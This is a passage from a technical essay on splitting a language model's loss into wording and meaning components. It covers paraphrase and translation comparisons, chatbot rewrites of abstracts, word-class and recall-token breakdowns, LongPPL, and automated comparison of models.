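Even perfect synonyms need not have equal losses. If one model scores two texts, *x* and *y*, that both have exactly the meaning *m*, the product rule gives them the same semantic component, which cancels and leaves only wording:

loss(*x*) − loss(*y*) = log p(*y* | *m*) − log p(*x* | *m*)

The right side need not be zero. Even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss on *x* if people express *m* that way less often. The two questions about chess could have different losses even if they meant the same thing, so differences in meaning aren't needed to explain why paraphrases score differently.

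If *x* means *m* but *y* means something slightly different, *n*, the difference in loss also has a semantic part, log p(*n*) − log p(*m*). Only the sum of the stylistic and semantic parts is observable. A difference of 2 nats could come entirely from wording, or from 5 nats of wording offset by 3 nats of meaning.

When the texts are translations, separate English and German models each have their own p(*m*), so the semantic components need not cancel. In a multilingual model, the choice of language is part of the wording. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to a document being in English and 0.05 to its being in German, the German version has an extra loss of 2.89 nats from the choice of language. If each loss is averaged over all the ways speakers might express *m*, the wording term becomes an entropy, and even perfect models would have equal expected losses in two languages only if that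 entropy were the same in both.

Random typing errors change a text's form with almost no change to its meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that randomly dropping characters at a rate of 0.15 multiplied the median perplexity per token by about 12.5 on one collection of texts and by 2.1 on another, though a reader could still understand most of the text. These ratios don't give the difference in total loss, because damaged words also split into different tokens.

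### Active and passive, terse and padded, marked and unmarked

"The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" describe the same event. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) found that in a training corpus of 100 million words, verbs like "bit", which describe someone acting on someone or something, appeared about ten times as often in the active voice as in the passive. If a model learned that ratio and these were the only two wordings, the active sentence would have a stylistic component of 0.095 nats and the passive sentence 2.398 nats. The difference of 2.303 nats would come from the choice of voice and would not measure the model's knowledge of the event.

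Experimental results are consistent with the direction of this estimate. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) found that active sentences scored higher than passive ones in every condition. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), which used older models such as GPT-2 and BERT, found correlations of 0.79 to 0.93 between active and passive scores across events. This fits a shared semantic component plus a fairly steady drop in score for the passive, because a constant difference does not affect a correlation.

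But analysts can't subtract the same 2.3 nats from every passive sentence. In the same corpus, the verb "last" appeared 5,666 times in the active voice and four times in the passive, which would imply a difference of 7.3 nats. Across verbs, the ratio of active to passive uses correlated only weakly (0.21) with how much lower models scored the passive. The right correction also depends on context, since the passive is a natural reply to "What happened to the man?" The passive also emphasises the man instead of the dog, so someone who counts emphasis as part of meaning would put the two sentences in different classes.

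Loss per token can also mislead when paraphrases differ in length. Suppose a model has a total loss of 10 nats on "The meeting is cancelled" and 14 nats on "Please note that the meeting is cancelled". If each word is one token, the averages are 2.5 and 2.0 nats. The longer sentence has the lower loss per token, although the model gave it about one fifty-fifth of the shorter sentence's probability. Only the difference in totals, 4 nats, fits the equation above. Poelman and de Lhoneux did not apply total loss to their paraphrases, which limits what the German experiment shows. The 4 nats in the example are purely stylistic only if "please note" counts as politeness and not as a separate request.

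Grammar sometimes forces a translator to add meaning. "My friend is here" does not give the friend's sex, but a translator into Spanish must choose between "Mi amigo está aquí" and "Mi amiga está aquí". If the model assigns equal probability to both, the Spanish sentence has an extra 0.693 nats of semantic loss. If an earlier sentence named the friend as María, the extra loss is close to zero. Similarly, Chinese verbs have no tense endings, so a translator into English must choose between "lives" and "lived". Two German translations of one English sentence may well contain the same forced addition, so agreement between them does not show that either matches the English in meaning.

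### Loss when the model can read the translation

A translation can also help divide the loss directly. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) defines cross-mutual information as how much the loss on a text falls when the model is given the text in another language. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 173 pairs of English and French news passages. Each model scores the same two sentences after three different contexts: the preceding sentence alone, that sentence plus the matching passage in the other language, and that sentence plus an unrelated news passage of equal length. The unrelated passage shows whether additional text lowers the loss regardless of its content.

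A perfect translation would give the model a passage's meaning and leave only the wording to predict. If the translation reduced the loss on the passage from 40 nats to 15, the semantic component would be 25 nats and the stylistic component 15. This method doesn't require summing over possible wordings, so it can handle longer passages.

A translation conveys some of the wording as well as the meaning. A French article shares names, numbers, related words and sentence order with its English version, and any drop in loss due to these would count as semantic. But a model that reads French badly would gain little from the French passage, so the semantic component would look too small. The division therefore depends partly on how well the model translates, which makes it hard to compare two models this way.

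### Averaging, taking the best, or summing

To get a score that doesn't depend on one wording, evaluators can combine the scores of several paraphrases. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, compared three ways of doing this. They trained English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on machine translations of the same documents, so the English and Spanish models should encode nearly the same information. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the Spanish one when each answer had only its original wording.

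They then had Claude write up to five alternative wordings of every option, right or wrong. They included the wrong options because replacing only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points. When they scored each option by its most probable wording, the gap between the two models fell to 0.3 points. Adding up the probabilities of each option's wordings left a gap of 0.6 points, but averaging their log probabilities widened it to 4.8.

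Janeiro and colleagues prefer to use the most probable wording because they want to test whether a model has learned a fact in at least one form. They argue that an average or a sum would test whether the fact is probable in every form. This is true of the average but not of the sum, which is high if even one wording is very probable.

The difference appears in the example from the previous section, where "Paris" has a probability of 0.25, "It's Paris" 0.20, "The capital is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.40.

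| Method | Loss for Paris (nats) | Loss for Lyon (nats) | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over wordings | 1.631 | 0.916 | Lyon |
| Loss of the best wording | 1.386 | 0.916 | Lyon |
| Loss of the summed probability | 0.511 | 0.916 | Paris |

Only the sum over wordings gives the semantic component, −log p(*m*), and identifies Paris as the meaning with the higher probability under the model. The loss of the most probable wording is always at least as high as the loss of the sum, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of wordings, which is 1.79 nats for six wordings. The most probable wording is a reasonable substitute for the sum when it has most of the probability in its class.

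Averaging has no such limit. Suppose the paraphraser also suggests "It would be Paris", and we move 0.001 of the probability in the table from "Lyon" to that string. The average loss for Paris rises to 2.950 nats, while the loss computed from the summed probability falls only from 0.511 to 0.509. One awkward paraphrase can thus make the average loss high even when the model gives most of its probability to the correct answer. The average is still useful for testing whether a model handles unusual wordings.

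Janeiro and colleagues found a smaller gap between two similarly trained models with the best wording than with the sum, but this doesn't show that the best wording measures meaning more accurately. The sum is also sensitive to how the paraphrases are chosen. If Claude's list covers more of the likely wordings in English than in Spanish, the Spanish model will appear to perform worse. The strings must also be mutually exclusive. Unless the score includes an end-of-answer marker, the probability of "Paris" already includes that of "Paris, France", so adding the two counts the longer answer twice.

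Summing over a few paraphrases of a long document removes almost none of the stylistic component. Suppose a document has 100 sentences and the wording of each contributes 5 nats, or 500 in total. Summing the probabilities of six complete versions gives a loss at most 1.79 nats lower than that of the most probable version. Six wordings of each sentence would combine into about 10^78 documents, far too many to score. An analyst could instead sum over six wordings of one sentence at a time, keeping the earlier text as written, but each sentence's loss would still be at most 1.79 nats lower than that of its most probable wording.

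## Rewriting documents to change only topic, style or facts

Comparing paraphrases shows how much wording affects the loss only if the meaning stays the same, which is hard to ensure with existing texts. Researchers can instead ask a chatbot to change only one aspect of a document. Zhang and Wu (2024) did this in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, apparently the earliest direct attempt to separate style from content in a model's loss on whole documents. They studied finetuning, or further training on a narrow collection of text such as medical papers. Finetuning lowers the loss on similar text, but this may be because the model has learned some medicine or just because it now predicts that every document will read like a medical paper.

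### Three factors and a subtraction

Zhang and Wu treat the probability of a document *x* as a product of three factors:

p(*x*) = p(topic) × p(facts | topic) × p(style | topic)

The topic is the overall theme, the facts are the detailed information, and the style is the structure, tone and word choice. Topic and facts roughly make up the meaning, so the first two factors correspond to the semantic component of the loss and the third to the stylistic component. Unlike the exact split by the product rule, this formula is approximate because it assumes that facts and style are independent given the topic.

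Nobody can observe the factors separately, but the subtraction used for paraphrases can compare two values of one factor. Suppose an abstract has an academic version and a casual version with the same topic and facts. The first two factors cancel, leaving

log [p(academic | topic) / p(casual | topic)] = loss(casual version) − loss(academic version)

The academic version comes first on the left and second on the right because a higher probability means a lower loss. A positive result means the model assigns the academic version a higher probability. Zhang and Wu write the right side in the opposite order, but their *l* is the negative of the loss, so the two forms agree. They average the result over many pairs of documents.

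Treating the average as the model's general preference for a style requires facts and style to be independent, but the subtraction itself does not.

### The rewritten documents

Zhang and Wu drew 1,000 abstracts at random from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 1,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. They had ChatGPT rewrite each abstract in four ways: in a casual style, as rap, on an unrelated topic such as art or finance, and in a counterfactual version that replaced the biomedical terms with other random ones. When changing an abstract's style, they told it to keep all the content, including the terminology. They also had it rewrite the web documents in an academic style, on a biomedical topic, and with different facts.

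Human annotators checked 100 rewrites of each kind and judged that between 93 and 100 followed the instructions, or around 95 percent by Zhang and Wu's own summary. The perplexities of the abstracts under the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model can be converted into losses:

| Version of the abstracts | Perplexity | Loss per token (nats) | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.66 | 1.733 | – |
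| Casual | 6.20 | 1.825 | 0.09 |
| Rap | 8.13 | 2.096 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated topic | 9.04 | 2.202 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | 9.29 | 2.229 | 0.50 |

As with paraphrases of unequal length, these per-token averages can mislead because the formula uses total losses. In Zhang and Wu's example, the original abstract has about 200 words and the casual version about 315. If the two had 400 and 600 tokens, the average losses in the table would give totals of about 693 and 1,095 nats, a difference of about 400. Multiplying the per-token difference by 400 tokens gives only 36 nats.

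### What the models learned from finetuning

Zhang and Wu finetuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to a million abstracts, then measured how the loss on each version had changed. If finetuning lowered the loss by 0.30 nats per token on the original abstracts but by only 0.20 on the casual versions, the 0.10 difference would be the part of the improvement that depended on academic style. Comparing changes in loss also cancels the effect of any oddities in the rewrites, provided that finetuning does not alter that effect.

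Topic and style accounted for most of the fall in loss on the abstracts and most of the rise in loss on web text. Facts accounted for a small part of each, though their contribution kept growing with more training. The models' preference for academic text over rap grew more than their preference for academic over casual text, as one would expect if they were adapting to the style of the abstracts.

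In the 13-billion-parameter model, the preferences for biomedical topics and academic style were strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a document, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to produce them. Beyond the hundredth token they were much weaker, but they kept growing with more abstracts and added up to a substantial change over a whole document. The effect of facts was more even across positions, since a document can introduce a new fact anywhere.

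Zhang and Wu tested how much capacity each kind of learning needed by finetuning the 7-billion-parameter model with only a small set of adjustable parameters, well under 0.1 percent as many as the full model has. The model learned topic and style about as well as with full finetuning, but it learned facts much less well when the training set was large. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, strengthened the preferences for topic and style but did not improve the learning of facts. It also reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the original model scored 46.6 percent. After finetuning on a million abstracts, it scored 46.5 percent at the lowest learning rate and 42.1 percent at the highest.

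Zhang and Wu found a similar pattern with court opinions and reviews of car products, although style changed less with the reviews, whose style was more varied to begin with. All three collections are narrow, so a model can lower its loss considerably by learning what their documents have in common. Pretraining uses a much broader mixture with no single topic or style to adapt to, so the proportions may be quite different there.

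### The check against question answering

If the difference in loss between true and counterfactual abstracts measures knowledge, it should grow as the model gets better at answering medical questions. Zhang and Wu tested the 7-billion-parameter model on six medical and biological subjects from MMLU. Its average score rose from 47.1 percent before finetuning to 47.5 after 10,000 abstracts, 48.1 after 100,000 and 48.7 after a million. The factual log ratio followed a similar curve.

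This is weak support, because the total gain is only 1.6 percentage points and the score in college biology did not improve. The preferences for biomedical topics and academic style also rose steadily with training, so they would have tracked the scores too. The experiments with limited capacity and higher learning rates are better evidence that the factual ratio measures something distinct, because it behaved differently there from the topic and style preferences.

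### What else changes in a rewrite

The example rewrites show how hard it is to change only one factor. The original abstract describes a vaccine study of 148 transplant patients. The rap version omits how many patients had each kind of transplant, two of the percentages, and when the follow-up tests took place (two weeks after the second dose). The model therefore has fewer facts to predict, which lowers the total loss and makes the rap style appear to add less loss than it does. Yet the annotators approved all 100 of the rap rewrites they checked.

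The counterfactual version refers to people who received "brain-pancreas" grafts. A model could assign this phrase a low probability without any information about the study, so the factual ratio partly measures whether phrases are plausible. Changing the topic also changes the facts, because results about a vaccine cannot carry over to the version about art, which describes painters experimenting with greyscale. The topic ratio therefore includes some of the effect of changing facts. Zhang and Wu acknowledge this in a side note and also point out that technical terms belong to both content and style. Their prompts treat terminology as content, so a casual abstract still contains terms like "antithymocyte globulins", and the measured difference in style covers only the wording around them.

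Newer chatbots also alter details. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared scientific abstracts with AI rewrites. Two raters independently noted lost details, changed notation, and undefined abbreviations in the rewrites.

Chatbots also have a style of their own. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to score personal narratives before and after AI systems revised them under a generic prompt. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 after revision by GPT-5.4, to 20.7 after revision by Claude Sonnet, and to 21.8 after revision by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In loss, these are drops of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 nats per token. The texts and the scoring model differ from Zhang and Wu's, but two of the three drops are larger than the 0.09 nats between academic and casual abstracts, so a chatbot's own style could easily hide or exaggerate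 a stylistic difference of that size.

*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to test AI judges, models the measured difference between a text and its rewrite as the sum of the effects of the intended change, accidental changes to the content, and other unintended changes, plus noise in the score. The unintended terms must be small compared with the intended one, but they need not be zero.

### Rewriting twice

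Comparing one rewrite with another can cancel some of the chatbot's influence. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. They have a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change that attribute back. They compare the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the first with the original.

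The researchers tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should have close to zero effect on the reward model's score. But GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review, even though the instructions did not ask for this. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and did not change after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2-point gain to the change of first letter, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the whole test, the double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many typos the researchers added.

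The same correction could apply to prediction loss. Suppose an academic abstract has a loss of 700 nats, its casual rewrite 900, and an academic rewrite of the casual version 660. The usual method subtracts the original's loss from the casual rewrite's and gives 200 nats for the change of style. Subtracting the academic rewrite's loss instead gives 240. The second figure is better if ChatGPT makes text about 40 nats more predictable in either style.

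Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. Both assumptions are doubtful for style. For example, a chatbot may add filler when it makes an abstract casual and remove it when it makes the text academic again. A double rewrite would then count the filler as part of casual style, which is correct only if "style" is defined to include filler.

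What counts as style is not settled. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) trained a system to separate the content of headlines from their style, and found that the "style" it learned was mostly grammatical structure. Changes to grammar and vocabulary can affect loss quite differently. In *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote sentences from a model's Japanese training documents while the model continued to train on the originals. Changing only the grammar raised the loss less than changing only the vocabulary. Rewrites that could change both raised it by an amount in between, because they replaced fewer words than the vocabulary-only rewrites did.

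### A ratio is not a share of the loss

Even a perfect pair of rewrites would show only how much more probable one version is than the other. If the model gives academic style a probability of 0.9 and casual style 0.1, the log ratio is 2.197. It is also 2.197 if the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01 and some other style has the remaining 0.9. But the loss due to academic style is 0.105 nats in the first case and 2.408 in the second.

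The result also depends on how the abstracts are rewritten. In the table, the difference due to style is four times as large for rap as for casual writing, although the original abstracts and the model are the same. Choosing a more extreme style, or changing fewer facts in each abstract, could make style look more important than facts.

The table also shows that counterfactual abstracts had a higher loss than any other version, so facts were not a minor influence on the model's predictions overall. The main result is about the change in loss from finetuning, which came mostly from topic and style, probably in part because the model had already learned many general facts about medicine in pretraining.

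### Whether style and knowledge are learned separately

If topic and style are mostly a matter of expectations at the start of a document, a model that is told what kind of document is coming should not need to learn them. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested this in *Conditional Language Learning with Context* by placing a sentence before each training document stating that it came from a medical textbook. They left this sentence out of the loss, so the model learned only to predict the document given the sentence, and they removed the sentence after training.

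Finetuning with the hint changed the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model's predictions on web text about half as much as ordinary finetuning did, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.036 compared with 0.082. Both methods reduced the loss on later parts of the medical documents equally. After training on 13 textbooks in turn, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 53.5 percent to 60.5 percent with the hint and 60.3 percent without it. This is better evidence than the rewrites that a model can gain knowledge without adapting as strongly to the genre, because the experiment changes what the model learns and then tests the result. However, the hint conveys both topic and style, so the experiment does not separate the two.

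Style can still affect how well a model learns facts. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text gave different details, the model favoured the newspaper-style version in 63.9 percent of tests. The figure was 64.8 percent when the test sentences were in novel style, so the preference did not come from the test sentences matching the style of the favoured text. The model also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text. Finetuning on the same facts in a different style might therefore change the factual ratio, even if the test documents stayed the same.

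In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed eight models as they trained on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, while Zhang and Wu's experiments used less than a billion. An AI judge's preference for the models' answers reached 90 percent of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Ratings of clarity and engagement levelled off early, but ratings of factual accuracy kept improving. These results agree with the finding that models learn style sooner than facts. However, the direct comparison included only six models, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). None of these measures is a prediction loss.

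### Whether lower loss means more facts

Researchers can also use documents whose facts have really changed, instead of having a chatbot invent false ones. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) took Wikipedia pages from a model's training data and continued training on their latest revisions, which have much the same style but contain new information. Perplexity fell steadily, but the models' recall of the facts rose and fell. In the longest run, recall peaked after three to five passes through the pages and then collapsed, while perplexity stayed low.

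The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and Wu's finding that models learn facts slowly but steadily. Mousavi and colleagues scored written answers to questions, and a model can lose the ability to answer without losing the probability it gives to the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that facts a model had learned from repeated statements, but could no longer give as answers, kept about 69 percent of their original gain in log probability. Zheng, Cai and colleagues similarly argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) that falling scores after further training often reflect a weaker grasp of the task rather than lost knowledge.

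A model's loss can also rise while its factual accuracy improves. Zhao and colleagues tested their Japanese-English model on fill-in-the-blank questions about facts in its biomedical training documents. The loss on sentences completed with the right answer fell at first and then rose, because the model was overfitting to the exact wording of its training text. Accuracy still improved for much of the time that this loss was rising, and over the whole run it went from 36.1 to 59.6 percent in English. The loss on wrong answers rose faster, so the right answer became more probable relative to the alternatives even as its own probability fell.

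## Sorting tokens by word class and by use of context

Researchers can avoid the risks of rewriting by leaving a text exactly as it is and sorting its tokens into classes. The average loss is then a weighted sum:

average loss = Σ (class's share of the tokens) × (class's average loss per token)

Function words such as "the", "of" and "she" do grammatical work, while content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs. With invented but plausible numbers, the sum might look like this:

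| Token class | Share of tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Contribution (nats) | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 50% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Content words | 35% | 4.0 | 1.40 | 65% |
| Punctuation | 15% | 1.0 | 0.15 | 7% |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 100% |

Content words make up about a third of these tokens but account for about two thirds of the loss, because they are much harder to predict. Cutting the loss on content words by 10 percent would lower the average loss by 0.14 nats, compared with only 0.06 nats for the same percentage cut on function words.

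Content words are also harder for real models to predict. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2 and found that 42.4 percent of content-word tokens in human-written text fell outside the model's ten most probable choices, compared with 12.0 percent of function-word tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that predictions of function words and punctuation settle in earlier layers than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

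Sorting tokens takes little computation, and the classes' contributions always add up to the total loss. However, a single token's loss can contain both stylistic and semantic components, and sorting assigns all of it to one class. The loss on function words is therefore not necessarily the stylistic component, nor is the loss on content words necessarily the semantic one.

### Identifying authors from content words or function words

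Scholars have long used function words to work out who wrote a text, because each writer tends to use them in much the same way whatever the subject. For example, Alexander Hamilton's use of "upon" helped distinguish his essays in the *Federalist Papers* from James Madison's. If function words carry style and content words carry meaning, a model that sees only function words should be much better at recognising an author than one that sees only content words.

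Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. They trained every model on 643,041 tokens and held back one book by each author for testing. They repeated this ten times with different random choices. The model trained on an author's other books always had the lowest loss on the held-back book, so choosing the lowest-loss model identified the author every time.

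They then trained new models on altered versions of the books. One version replaced every function word with a single marker, another did the same to content words, and a third replaced each word with its part of speech, such as "noun".

| Version of the books | Authors whose books the models reliably distinguished |
|---|---|
| Full text | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
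| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant (p = 0.10) and varied by author. Austen's model distinguished her books very clearly by content words but not at all by function words. For Ruth Plumly Thompson, who wrote many of the *Oz* books, function words worked better than content words. These results come from t-tests, which measure how consistent a difference in loss is, not how many nats each word class contributes to an author's signature.

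Content words could identify an author through style or subject matter. One writer may prefer "remarked" where another writes "said", but writers also return to the same subjects. All fourteen of L. Frank Baum's books in the experiment are set in Oz, so a model trained on thirteen of them has already seen many of the names and places in the fourteenth. A low loss on Baum's content words may therefore reflect the shared setting rather than his style.

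Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, show that a classifier meant to detect style can learn content instead. They trained classifiers to tell English translations of the Bible apart, and controlled how much content the translations shared. When two translations supplied entirely different passages in training, the classifier reached 94.9 percent accuracy on test data arranged the same way, but only 55.3 percent, barely better than guessing, when both translations supplied the same passages in the test. It had mostly learned which content went with which label. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored between 86 and 89 percent however the test data were arranged.

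Stropkay and colleagues could not run this check because novelists do not write the same book twice in different styles. Their closest substitute is the fifteenth *Oz* book. The publisher credited it to Baum, but scholars now believe Thompson wrote it. Models trained on Thompson's *Oz* books had a lower loss on it than models trained on Baum's. Both authors used the same setting, so subject matter is less likely to explain the result, although each author also invented their own characters.

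Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, also found that function words reveal no more about authorship than other words. They finetuned language models to identify which of 27 novelists wrote a single sentence, then masked words in sentences from novels left out of the finetuning data. Masking all the function words reduced accuracy, but masking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it further, by about 8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.5 percent for Flan-T5 XL. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the model had memorised some of the novels. It could name the author of a third of the excerpts even before finetuning, and random masking may have hidden rare words that it needed to recognise them. Flan-T5 XL showed almost no sign of memorisation, and the two kinds of masking reduced its accuracy about equally.

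Among function words, Flan-T5 relied most on pronouns. Pronouns partly reflect style, such as first-person narration, but they also depend on whom the story is about. "She" and "her" were among the words that best identified sentences written by women, perhaps because women wrote about women more often.

A model's internal representations of function words can also carry information about a text's topic. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) examined two models' representations of words in abstracts from different specialties. In later layers, the representations of function words were almost as informative about the topic as those of nouns. This is further evidence against treating function words as pure style, though it does not show that the topic makes them hard to predict.

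### Tokens recalled from earlier in the text

Researchers can also sort tokens by what a model needs to predict them, rather than by word class. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) did this to explain why some new model designs had a higher loss than standard ones. Standard models use attention, which lets them draw directly on any earlier token. The new designs used gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens through fixed filters and take less compute to run on long texts.

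Arora and colleagues suspected that the new models were bad at recalling earlier parts of a text. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later repeats "Tim", a model should predict "Rice". They counted a token as recalled if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but appeared no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without using the earlier text.

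Only 6.4 percent of tokens met this definition, but on average they accounted for 82 percent of the gap in loss between attention and gated convolutions. The figures for an attention model with 125 million parameters and a gated-convolution model called Hyena, with 158 million, show how this can happen:

| Token class | Share of tokens | Attention loss (nats) | Hyena loss (nats) | Contribution to the gap (nats) |
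|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled tokens | 6.4% | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.054 |
| Other tokens | 93.6% | 2.52 | 2.51 | −0.009 |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.40 | 2.45 | 0.05 |

The contributions do not add up exactly because the published losses are rounded. Recalled tokens contribute about 0.05 nats to the attention model's average loss, or 2 percent of it, but they account for the entire gap in loss between the two models. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a Hyena model predicted recalled tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

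A breakdown like this could help an overseer see why a new model improved. If its loss dropped mainly on recalled tokens, the improvement would reflect better use of the document rather than more knowledge of the world. But a token counts as recalled only if an exact word pair repeats. If an article introduces "Tim Rice" and later calls him "Mr Rice", the pair "Mr Rice" is new, so "Rice" counts as an ordinary token even though the model has to recall the name. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that models often need looser kinds of recall, for example between synonymous phrases.

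*Just read twice* (2024) later used this division to evaluate recurrent models, which process a text in order and store information about it in a fixed-size memory. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) combined the division with word classes. It compared two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models with closely matched training, one using only attention and the other a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words, but the two models had almost equal loss on long sequences that repeated earlier text.

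The hybrid's advantage was larger on content words even after Li and Merrill adjusted for several factors, including that content words tend to be rarer and harder to predict. They suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the people, objects and events in a document. The hybrid also had an unusually large advantage on one function word, "there" in phrases like "there is", possibly because such phrases introduce something new.

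Li and Merrill propose that developers training a model report the loss on selected groups of tokens as well as the average loss. This takes little extra computation, since the developer has already computed the loss on every token. In a trial with smaller models, the loss on copied tokens revealed a weakness in a purely recurrent design, and the loss on other selected tokens distinguished the designs more clearly than the average loss did.

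### Tokens that need distant context

A repeated pair of tokens is only indirect evidence that a model needs earlier text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this need directly by removing the earlier text. They used one model, the evaluator, to compute the loss on each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token is a "key token" if it meets two conditions:

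- loss with short context − loss with full context > 2 nats
- loss with full context < 2 nats

The first condition requires that the distant text make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires that the token's probability with the full text be above 0.135, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on key tokens alone.

Fang and colleagues based the idea on LongEval, a test in which a model must find the number in one record from a long list. Most of the words in the answer restate the question, and only the number requires the list. A model's accuracy on the test was closely related to its loss on the number and almost unrelated to its loss on the other words. The two conditions together separated the number from the other words with 98.2 percent accuracy.

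They then computed LongPPL on 50 government reports and compared it with several models' scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that involve long documents. The correlation was −0.96, so models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher. For ordinary perplexity on the same reports, the correlation was only −0.11. Fewer than 10 percent of the tokens met even the first condition, so an average over all tokens mostly reflected ones that had little to do with handling long documents.

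Distant text may still help predict the other tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context length improved the prediction of more than 40 percent of tokens in almost every setting tested. Most of these improvements are presumably below the 2-nat threshold.

LongPPL also depends on the evaluator. When Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. They needed a separate evaluator that handled long texts well, though one with 8 billion parameters was enough. This could be a problem for measuring the most advanced models. If only a new model can predict a token from the full text, the evaluator will fail to predict it and the second condition will exclude it, so the new model's score will not reflect that advantage.

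Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LongPPL to plan training in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*. They trained models in 109 configurations and fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of LongPPL from a model's size and the amount of training on short and long texts. Its average error was below 2 percent on models larger than those used to fit it. With enough training, however, the formula would predict a negative loss, which is impossible. They also introduced ShortPPL, which covers tokens that the evaluator predicts fairly well and that distant text makes no easier to predict. Neither measure includes tokens that distant text makes only slightly easier to predict.

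Because key tokens are rare, LongPPL can be unreliable on a single document. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were occasionally extremely large. LongPPL is also of little use on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare ways of writing out reasoning steps and obtained correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

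Researchers can also use token classes to change what a model learns. Fang and colleagues gave more weight in training to tokens that benefited from distant text, which raised accuracy on LongEval by up to 22 percentage points. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) likewise suggest in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that models may struggle with long texts partly because training normally gives every token equal weight.

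### Finding the differences automatically

All of these methods require researchers to choose the classes in advance. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead searches for groups of words that one model predicts better than another. It describes each word in a large text collection by 770 numbers. The first 768 come from a separate language model and represent the word in its context, and the last two are the probabilities that the two compared models gave it.

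The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each word as a combination of a few of 3,000 features. For each feature, they collect up to 50 words that display it most strongly, and they keep the group if the two models typically assign its words very different probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words in each remaining group have in common, and the researchers check the description by hand.

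Tjuatja and Neubig applied this method to about 80 million words from websites, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 8.77 per word, compared with 9.86 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model did better on groups such as dialect speech, author names in bibliographies and book titles beginning with "Or", while the smaller model was better at predicting tabs in stories.

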